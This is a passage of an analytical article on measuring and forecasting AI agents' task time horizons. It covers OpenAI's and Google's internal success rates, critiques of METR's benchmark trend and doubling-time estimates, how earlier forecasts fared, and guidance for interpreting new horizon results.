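The order is similar for broader categories of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

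For some of this work, how long a task takes a person may be a poor guide to its difficulty. Monitoring a training run for four hours may require only a few decisions, while writing serving code for four hours requires many, and one mistake can break the result. Task length could also explain some of the spread in success rates if monitoring jobs are usually shorter.

Because the rates differ so much, a change in which tasks people delegate can be mistaken for a change in ability. If a fifth of tasks were monitoring and the rest were serving code, agents would succeed 36% of the time. If monitoring rose to half of tasks, they would succeed 52% of the time without having improved at either.

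Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. In January, its agents mostly produced research and infrastructure code for researchers. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work at which agents succeed most often. A shift toward that work would exaggerate the rise from 23% to 46%. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks than before, which would hide some of the improvement.

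OpenAI has warned that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). It could largely resolve this by recalculating October's rates with March's mix of tasks. Until then, the size of any real improvement is uncertain, but some improvement is likely, because the mix would have to shift a great deal to double the rate within the same range of task lengths.

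### Google's chart

Google released its data alongside its Gemini 4 Argon model. In *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*, thezvi notes that the 217-page safety report contains a new assessment of how far AI has automated research inside Google DeepMind, but complains that the report gives no way to interpret many of its scores. The chart of success by task length resembles OpenAI's but covers only one period, so it can't show whether success rates are changing.

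Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) states in its headings that AI research has not accelerated significantly from end to end, and that people remain involved even where AI has automated some components. The assessment draws on a survey of only 12 senior staff, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026).

The company's other measures give very different impressions of how much work Argon and its predecessors do. AI writes more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but staff handed only 11.9% of code changes entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April, and still had to edit the rest. Argon solves about half of the tasks in an internal test. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, meaning that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction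 while a person supervised. None of the work that Anthropic measured ran entirely without people.

These percentages can't be converted into time horizons. A person may edit a code change that was already good enough, and a company can let AI write most of its code while people decide what every piece should do. Google also tracks its models with an index of 92 tests, which has risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference is not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributes to more investment and computing power rather than to AI speeding up the research.

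### Naam's comparison with METR's chart

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues against the best-known charts by comparing 80% horizons. Naam puts the horizon at about 9 minutes for tasks inside Google and 16 minutes for tasks inside OpenAI.

Naam estimates each company's benchmark horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, counting every five points as a doubling. This gives about 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times their internal figures. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, projected horizons more than 100 times as long as the internal ones. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart would imply.

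#### The adjustment for hopeless requests

The 16-minute figure includes an upward correction for failures that a better model might not have avoided. Researchers sometimes give an agent an ambiguous or impossible task, and sometimes the tools it relies on break. Naam tried to allow for these failures and found that doing so made little difference to the conclusions.

An 80% horizon is very sensitive to this correction. The table below shows the horizons for requests that an agent could have completed, assuming that the same share of requests at every length was impossible. The calculation starts from the curve through OpenAI's two October rates.

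| Impossible requests | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |
| 10% | 3 h | 32 min |
| 20% | 4 h 6 min | 56 min |

If 10% of requests are impossible, the 50% horizon rises by about a third, but the 80% horizon doubles. The top row contains no correction, so its 16 minutes match Naam's figure only by chance. Naam is still right that the gap remains, because a benchmark horizon of 9 hours would be more than nine times as long as the 56 minutes in the bottom row.

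Whether to exclude all such failures is also debatable. A competent colleague would ask what an ambiguous request meant. An agent that instead spends an hour on the wrong problem has shown a real weakness, and METR's carefully worded tasks hardly test for it.

#### The benchmark side is an extrapolation

The 6 and 9 hours come from Naam's conversion, not from METR measurements. A similar conversion predicted 5.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes on an earlier version of the model. If Naam's conversion is too high by the same factor, the gap shrinks from 33 times to about 19 times at OpenAI and from 41 times to about 23 times at Google.

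#### Whose time counts

Kwa and colleagues timed people who were new to the work, but an OpenAI researcher who hands over part of a project usually knows it well. Naam allows for up to a tenfold difference in time because of this, and METR measured differences of 5 to 18 times in an experiment on its own code.

Dividing the gap by these factors gives a wide range of results. A 33-fold gap divided by 5 leaves a difference of almost seven times. A 19-fold gap divided by 10 leaves a difference of about two times, and dividing it by 18 leaves almost no difference. METR's factors come from a handful of repairs to one codebase, so we can't use them to determine which result is closest to the truth.

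The division is also valid only if OpenAI's estimates refer to someone who knows the project, and OpenAI says only that they are the time "a human" would take. If the estimates are for a newcomer, they already match METR's definition, and familiarity explains none of the gap. OpenAI could clarify this by having researchers record how long they spend on a sample of similar tasks, then estimating the length of those tasks by the same method.

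#### Why 80% makes the gap look larger

Small changes in success rates move Naam's 80% horizons much more than they would move 50% horizons, especially with data like these. If OpenAI's two October rates had been 48% and 33% instead of 46% and 35%, the same calculation would have given an 80% horizon of 34 minutes. Rates of 44% and 37% would have given less than 4 minutes. With the same changes, the 50% horizon would have stayed between about 1 hour 35 minutes and 2 hours 35 minutes.

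Those swings are large because the calculation extends the curve well below two hours. Results on short tasks would make the 80% horizon more certain, but errors in the human times would still tend to shorten it. METR measured how long people took on most of its shorter tasks, while OpenAI's times are all estimates, so these errors probably shorten OpenAI's 80% horizon more than METR's.

METR's 50% time horizon for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours, 18 times as long as the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's October rates. This comparison doesn't require converting from the index. Familiarity could in principle account for the whole difference, but only if its effect were as large as the largest gap METR found between newcomers and maintainers.

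Some of the gap probably comes from the work itself. METR had noticed that agents do worse relative to people as the budget for a task grows, and work on training runs and serving systems can use a lot of expensive computing. This could explain why agents do worse at OpenAI than on cheap benchmark tasks of the same length. It could not explain any difference that comes from timing newcomers, because that affects the length assigned to a task, not how hard the task is for an agent.

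#### Whether the gap is growing

The claim of slow growth also depends on the success threshold. At METR's usual doubling time of 4.3 months, horizons would have roughly tripled between March and October. OpenAI's own version of the capability index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, which the five-point rule would convert to nearly a fourfold increase over seven months. The curves through OpenAI's two pairs of rates give a 2.6-fold increase at the 50% threshold, but at 80% the horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes.

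The odds of success improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, so the curve became flatter. Impossible requests and broken tools could explain this, because they limit the success rate at every task length, however good the model is. Alternatively, the agents may have become more capable without becoming much more reliable. The two success rates published for each month are consistent with either explanation.

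METR's chart has shown the same thing over a short period. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* puts that model's 80% horizon at 27 minutes, against 25 minutes for GPT-5 three months earlier. Over those months the 50% horizon more than doubled. The 80% horizon barely grew in late 2025, but METR's result for Mythos Preview the following May was nearly seven times as long. So four months of OpenAI data at 80% are too few to conclude that performance on real work is falling steadily further behind the benchmark.

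Naam's broader point is better supported than the exact multiples. Without help, agents that pass benchmark tasks lasting days fail most of the half-day tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. But a factor of 33 or 41 overstates how far METR's chart exaggerates ability, because part of that factor comes from the index conversion and probably a larger part comes from using different people's times on the two sides of the comparison.

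### What the choice to delegate hides

The 46% success rate covers only the tasks that people chose to delegate, so it does not mean that agents can do nearly half of OpenAI's research. If researchers keep the tasks they expect agents to fail at, the rate is higher than it would be across all their work. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produced between January and August. Infobae reports that researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, however, some researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent.

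The ease of starting agents has the opposite effect and lowers the success rate. When starting another agent takes only a minute of someone's attention, it makes sense to try tasks that will probably fail. OpenAI's researchers ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per person per day in October, up from 0.5 in May, and two-thirds of them had at least four agents working at once during peak use. The median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at list prices.

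Suppose a researcher delegates four tasks to AI agents, each with a 75% chance of success, and later adds six harder tasks with a 25% chance each. The success rate would fall from 75% to 45% even though the agents haven't changed and the expected number of successes has risen from 3 to 4.5. As models improve and people trust them with harder work, the same effect can keep a success rate flat or slow its rise.

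Grouping tasks by how long they take people removes only part of this effect, because two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. METR avoids the effect by giving every model the same tasks, while OpenAI's researchers give each new model whatever work they need done that month.

Some recorded successes may also be failures. TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to fix. A classifier that reads the session soon afterwards may miss a flaw that only appears when someone scales up the experiment. METR's scoring programs can miss similar flaws, but METR at least knows the correct result of each task.

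Agents with a low success rate can still be useful. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. The poll was small and the choice was hypothetical, but the preference is plausible because an agent that fails half the time can save a great deal of work if it is fast and its failures are easy to spot.

The rates would also be easier to interpret with a human success rate for comparison. METR's baseliners succeeded in only about half of their attempts at its longer tasks. If OpenAI's researchers would give up on a third of the four-to-eight-hour requests, the agents' 35% success rate would be about half the human rate.

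A company could remove most of these doubts by choosing tasks at random from its researchers' plans, before anyone decides which to delegate. It would then give each task separately to an agent and to a team member who records the time. A hundred tasks averaging four hours would take 400 hours of researchers' time, or about ten working weeks for one person.

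## Using time horizons in forecasts

Forecasting when AI agents will manage month-long or year-long tasks requires the best models' current horizon and a growth rate. METR estimates the growth rate by fitting a line through the horizons of successive models.

### How METR fits the trend

METR plots the logarithm of each model's 50% horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line:

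log₂ h = a + d / T

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date in months and a sets the height of the line. T is the doubling time, because the logarithm rises by one each time d increases by T.

The trend line includes only models that set a record. METR had horizons for 33 models on TH1, 17 of which set records, and for 14 models on TH1.1, 11 of which did. Leaving out the rest keeps small, cheap models from lowering a line that is meant to follow the best ones.

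A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth. METR compared this with linear growth, which adds the same number of minutes each month, and hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity on a finite date. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, the exponential fitted much better than either. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

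This is a good reason to describe past growth as exponential, but it is little guide to how long that growth will last. A slight acceleration would also be almost impossible to notice at first. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months. The first two doublings take 6.8 months instead of 7.2, a difference far too small to detect. The first five take 14.7 months instead of 18. But the total time stays below 36 months however many doublings follow, so the horizon would become infinite within three years.

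### Estimates of the doubling time

METR's published doubling times range from about three months to more than six, depending on the period and the suite. The last row comes from the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues.

| Models and suite | Doubling time | Interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, TH1 | 6.4 months | 5.3 to 7.3 | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, TH1 | 5.4 months | 4.2 to 6.9 | 4.6 times |
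| Since 2023, TH1.1 | 4.3 months | 3.5 to 5.3 | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, TH1 | 3.6 months | — | 10 times |
| Since 2024, TH1.1 | 2.9 months | — | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 2.1 to 4.9 | 10 times |

METR rounds the first figure up to seven months, the same figure it announced in March 2025. The November interval excludes this long-run rate but includes both TH1.1 rates. It therefore supports the view that growth in recent years has been faster than the long-run rate since 2019, but it is not evidence of a further acceleration during 2026.

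*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) calculated a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, almost the same as METR's 131. The paper used METR's horizons, so the agreement confirms METR's arithmetic more than its measurements.

Estimates of the doubling time over short periods are unstable. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put it at about 135 days for the first part of 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Five months later, METR estimated 109 days on the same suite for the whole period since 2024, shorter than Greenblatt's figure for either year.

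One or two estimates determine the slope of a trend line fitted to a short period. If the record horizon rises eightfold in a year, the doubling time is 4 months. If the last estimate is twice the true value, the real increase is fourfold and the doubling time is 6 months. If it is half the true value, the doubling time is 3 months. Over the seven years since GPT-2, with about 16 doublings, the same error would change the doubling time by only about a third of a month.

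For this reason, Lee suggested in April 2026 that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". Changing the suite alone cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. Still, Epoch AI found faster growth on three of the four measures it examined, so noise in METR's data probably isn't the whole explanation. Some acceleration is likely, but the current rate is uncertain by a factor of more than two.

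### Errors of level and errors of slope

The time until models reach a target horizon H depends on the current horizon h and the doubling time T:

months to wait = T × log₂(H / h)

If h is wrong by a factor of k, the forecast date moves by T × log₂(k) months, however distant the target is. ErnestScribbler found that a timing error shared by all tasks could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move the date by about 4 months at the November rate, or by more than 8 months at seven months per doubling. Errors in h therefore move the date less when growth is faster.

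| Error in the level | Doublings | Shift in the date at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.6 | 2 months |
| 2.3 times | 1.2 | 4 months |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 12 months |
| 33 times | 5.0 | 18 months |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 24 months |

Naam finds a 33-fold gap between benchmark horizons and work inside OpenAI. If agents improved equally fast at both, the gap would therefore delay a forecast by a year and a half. Naam accepts that exponential growth makes up even a 100-fold difference in about seven doublings, but argues that the gap is widening.

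An error in the doubling time T changes the slope of the forecast, so its effect grows with the distance to the target. With a doubling time of 2.1 months, the time horizon grows 52-fold in a year, compared with 5.5-fold for a doubling time of 4.9 months. The next table starts from a time horizon of 40 hours on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra.

| Target horizon | At 2.1 months | At 3.6 months | At 4.9 months |
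|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hours (five work weeks) | 4.9 months (January 2027) | 8.4 months (May 2027) | 11.4 months (August 2027) |
| 2,000 hours (about a work year) | 11.9 months (August 2027) | 20.3 months (May 2028) | 27.7 months (December 2028) |

For the 200-hour target, the dates span six and a half months, so an error in the level by a factor of 2.3 matters about as much as the uncertainty in the slope. For the work-year target, the dates span 16 months, and the slope matters far more. Counting from the November update instead of the launch would add two and a half months to every date.

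Kinniment and colleagues extend their own naive extrapolation, which assumes that the trend continues, to July 2027. For the middle of that month, the arithmetic above gives a horizon of about 300 hours at the central rate, and about 170 and 1,240 hours at the ends of the interval. After less than a year of extrapolation, the estimates range from about a month's work to more than half a year's.

Forecasts for work inside companies are subject to both kinds of error. OpenAI's published success rates imply a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes in October 2026, doubling about every five months. At that rate, agents would reach Astra's benchmark horizon of 40 hours on OpenAI's own tasks in July 2028, after 4.2 doublings. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months instead, they would reach it in January 2028. The five-month figure is based on data from only two months, and the mix of delegated tasks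 changed between them, so we can't be very confident in either date.

### How a fitted trend can mislead

#### Lucky records

Choosing only record-setting models favours those whose estimates came out too high. Suppose three equally good models have a true horizon of 10 hours, and each estimate is equally likely to be 7, 10 or 14 hours. The highest estimate is 14 hours about 70% of the time, and it averages 12.7 hours. The record overstates the true horizon by about 27% on average, even though each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

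A constant bias of this kind raises the trend line without changing its slope. The slope becomes too steep if the bias grows, as it will when METR tests more models of similar ability or when estimates become noisier near the top of a task suite. If the bias grew from zero to 27% in one year, a true doubling time of 4 months would appear to be 3.6 months.

The February 2026 results show how noisy comparisons between successive models can be. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at nearly three times that of Claude Opus 4.5, and on the same day gave GPT-5.3-Codex a shorter horizon than GPT-5.2. tdo thought noise was the likely cause. An inflated record can also hide the next real improvement, because a better model whose estimate happens to be too low falls below the record and is left out of the fit.

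#### Narrow bands

Some forecasters put an uncertainty band around the trend by repeatedly resampling the models on the chart at random and refitting the line. This band shows how closely the models lie to a line, but it leaves out uncertainty about the tasks, which are the same for all the models. If METR had overestimated the length of all its longest tasks, the horizons of all the strongest models would rise together. The points would still lie close to a line, so the band would stay narrow even though the slope was wrong.

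METR computes its own intervals for the doubling times on TH1 and TH1.1 by resampling task families, tasks and attempts, which is a better method. Neither method accounts for the chance that growth will speed up or slow down after the last data point, which may be the largest uncertainty in a forecast.

#### Doublings are not equal steps

Nguyen and Fithian found that increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, extends this objection to measuring AI capability in general. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or that a new model was a big leap, require a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than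 another, but not by how much.

Lewis's objection defeats claims such as "AI became ten times as capable this year". It is weaker against forecasts of task length, because an hour is a well-defined unit and tests can refute a claim such as "the length of task that a model completes half the time has grown tenfold". The objection applies again when a forecaster uses that length to draw conclusions about usefulness or danger.

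Hours of human work may also mean something different for longer tasks. In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR pointed out on Planned Obsolescence that several people can't usefully split the work of debugging one failing test, but they can divide a month-long software project fairly well. Most projects that take a person years may be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. In that case, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could work on projects of almost any size, with some agents planning and others carrying out the parts, and time horizons would rise sharply without a matching jump in ability.

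Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need instead of one person. The two times hardly differ for tasks of up to about 20 hours, but they could differ greatly for the targets in the table above. A forecast of a 2,000-hour horizon is therefore less informative than it looks, even if it is right.

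### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters who expected time horizons to grow very fast in 2025 were wrong, and so were those who expected growth to slow before horizons reached a working day.

| Forecast | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fast scenario for 2025, described by Greenblatt | 8 hours at 50% by August 2025 | 2 h 17 min (GPT-5) |
| *AI 2027* curve | 4 hours at 80% by the end of 2025 | 32 minutes (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) |
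| Cole Wyeth, 2025 | Below even the slower trend before 8 to 16 hours | About 12 hours in February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6), above that trend |
| Ajeya Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours at 50% by the end of 2026 (15 to 40) | About 40 hours in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) |

The 8-hour figure was not Greenblatt's central forecast, though Greenblatt had thought there were reasonably good arguments for such a jump because companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning. In August 2025, Greenblatt concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than before. GPT-5 fell short of 8 hours by a factor of 3.5, a gap that would take about eight months to close at that year's rate of progress. Opus 4.6 passed 8 hours six months after GPT-5.

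#### The *AI 2027* curve

Readers checked the scenario's chart of projected horizons as soon as METR published GPT-5's results. In the discussion under tdo's post, a commenter noted that the 80% horizon would have to grow almost tenfold from GPT-5's 25 minutes in under five months to match the chart. By the end of the year, the best 80% horizon had grown by only seven minutes, to 32 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Another commenter found that scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, were also lower than the scenario projected, at about 75% instead of 85%.

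Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that the curve was a simplified version of the team's model, but accepted that it was reasonable to judge the team by it. He added that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the full model's central path to a superhuman coder in March 2027. This supports the model less than it seems to, because the team had selected paths that reached the milestone in 2027, and GPT-5's result is not a demanding test of a model flexible enough to allow both that result and the milestone.

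The scenario's horizon curve has stayed too high. According to Naam, it had models completing tasks that take months by late 2026, while METR put Astra at about a week, even at the easier 50% threshold. Yet thezvi reports that METR's estimate of AI's effect on the pace of research at Anthropic was several months ahead of the same scenario. The curve was therefore a poor guide to AI's effect on research, which it was supposed to help predict.

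#### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Cotra's forecast shows how much can depend on the choice of trend. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra raised the median to 24 because growth might have accelerated. This was sensible given the data at the time. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 using the doubling time since 2023 on TH1 gives about 26 hours. Two weeks after the forecast, METR released TH1.1, on which the same calculation gives about 45 hours.

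By early March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it. If horizons double every 3.6 months from Astra's 40 hours, they will reach about 85 hours by New Year, so the second guess may be closer than the first. Both comparisons are loose, because METR measured Astra on a task suite that did not exist when Cotra made the forecasts.

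Cotra had also given a 10% probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2026. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks when they worked alone. Time horizons grew faster than Cotra expected, but full automation has not arrived. Automatically raising the 10% with each new horizon would have made the forecast less accurate.

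#### Horizons without written reasoning

Forecasts of time horizons are harder to score for models that answer without writing down their reasoning. GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes, and the researchers who tested GPT-6 Astra guessed that its horizon was 15 to 40 minutes. That is 2.3 to 3.7 doublings, a marked acceleration over the trend in *Think Fast*, the earlier study whose tasks they used. A forecast that extended that trend would have been much too low.

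Other calculations from the same results lead to a different conclusion about the forecast. Removing the benchmarks on which Astra's success hardly varied lowers its horizon to 9 minutes. The median horizon across the benchmarks that gave a usable one is 2 to 3 minutes, about the same as GPT-5.5's overall figure. However, a median of separate horizons is not strictly comparable with a single fit to all the tasks. Nobody can say how far off the forecast was until someone adds real several-hour tasks to this suite.

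### Why forecasters still disagree

#### Superhuman researchers in 2027

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier. The forecasts cover two milestones: a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could take over AI research, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work. Every forecaster on the team now expects the first in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give the second a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Mother Jones reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told readers the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 "after all".

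The largest single reason for the team's change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Time horizons mattered less. Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration only about a 4% chance, and a result that surprising should change a forecast a good deal. But METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times, the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range Greenblatt had expected, according to thezvi. A three-year shift in a median is a lot to rest on an estimate that uncertain, especially when outsiders cannot see most of the evidence for it.

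Forecasts also depend on how long a horizon AI needs to transform research. At least one forecaster assumed in early 2026 that companies would need models with horizons of about six months, or roughly 1,000 hours, for AI to double their pace of progress. METR's figures for Anthropic imply that AI was already speeding up the company's progress by a factor of about 1.6 when the best public model had a horizon of about 40 hours, though Anthropic's internal models may have had longer ones. The difference between 40 and 1,000 hours is 4.6 doublings, or 17 months at the November rate. A wrong guess about the required horizon can therefore make a forecast more wrong than any of the statistical problems with the horizon estimates can.

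According to Mother Jones, even most people who worry about extreme risks still think those risks are a few years away, not a few months. Cotra has said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and has also called for far more and better evidence.

#### Slower growth

Other forecasters accept the benchmark trend but expect it to slow. One argument is that growth since 2024 has come from scaling up reinforcement learning, which began as a very small part of training compute. A company can increase a small part tenfold quite cheaply, but once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of the total, it can grow only as fast as the company's whole computing budget. Horizons might then go back to doubling every seven months.

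Naam cites a related finding by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much came from AI itself. If they are right, progress depends on investors' willingness to keep spending more, and the acceleration would not reinforce itself the way one driven by AI might.

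No slowdown had appeared by September 2026. From Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Astra, the record rose from 5.3 to about 40 hours in a little over nine months, doubling every 3.2 months across two different suites. If the doubling time returned to seven months from that point, the 200-hour horizon would arrive in January 2028 instead of May 2027, and the work-year horizon in December 2029 instead of May 2028. The two sides' forecasts for the benchmark therefore differ by eight months to a year and a half, which is less than the tone of the debate suggests.

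#### From the benchmark to automation

Critics such as Witkin, Marcus and Naam object to the step from longer horizons to automated jobs, and a more precise doubling time would not resolve their objections. Witkin quotes and rejects the AI Futures Project's description of METR's suite as "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Marcus says that METR's chart covers only software and that nothing guarantees the curve will continue. Naam wants forecasters to start from records of real work instead.

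Malo and colleagues set out the missing steps for one economic prediction, that companies will use agents to build software they now buy. The prediction requires more capable agents, more people building software, software that competes with paid products, and customers who switch. The evidence for the earliest steps is strong. Horizons have grown, and Malo and colleagues found 575 possible open-source alternatives to selected commercial products. The evidence for the later steps is mixed. In one survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functions itself, yet purchased software gained share in US investment.

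Their explanation is that writing the program is only part of the cost. A company also has to check it, move its data across, maintain it for years and bear the risk that it fails. Agents that complete longer tasks reduce the cost of writing software, but may not reduce the other costs nearly as much. Malo and colleagues call their projections of agents' abilities an extrapolation, not a forecast of what customers will do.

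The critics are right that each link needs its own evidence. But most of them give no dates or probabilities, so their views are harder to test than those in the table of past forecasts. It has been true at every point since 2019 that the curve may not continue, but knowing this would not have helped anyone predict where it would be in 2026. Naam's approach is more useful because it produces numbers that we can check against next year's company data.

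### How to read a new horizon result

The following rules are for someone who sees a headline about a new record and wants to know how much to change a forecast.

- **Check the suite, the threshold and the version of the model.** Compare the result only with others from the same suite, and preferably from the same report. Treat any figure above 16 hours on TH1.1 as a lower limit.
- **Ignore small differences.** When two estimates each have an interval of a factor of two in both directions, and their errors are strongly correlated, a ratio below about 1.5 is compatible with no difference at all.
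- **Compare the result with the trend, not with the previous record.** Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5.3 hours on TH1.1. At 4.3 months per doubling, a model exactly on trend would have had a horizon of 8 hours. The estimate of 12 hours was therefore only about two and a half months ahead of schedule, and its interval ran from two and a half months behind to 13 months ahead.
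- **Don't recalculate the doubling time after one model.** Wait until models from more than one developer have departed from the trend in the same direction, ideally on a second measure as well.
- **Give a range of dates that includes both kinds of error.** For the 200-hour horizon, the central date is May 2027. If one treats the uncertainty in the slope and a 2.3-fold error of level as independent, the range runs from about December 2026 to October 2027.
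- **Write down in advance what the horizon is supposed to predict.** A forecast that AI will double the pace of research at a given horizon can fail because the horizon arrives late or because it was the wrong threshold, and only a written forecast shows which of these happened.
- **Test the step to real work separately.** An employer can try agents on a random sample of its own tasks every few months. Twenty or thirty tasks are too few for a precise horizon, but enough to show whether agents complete most of them or hardly any.
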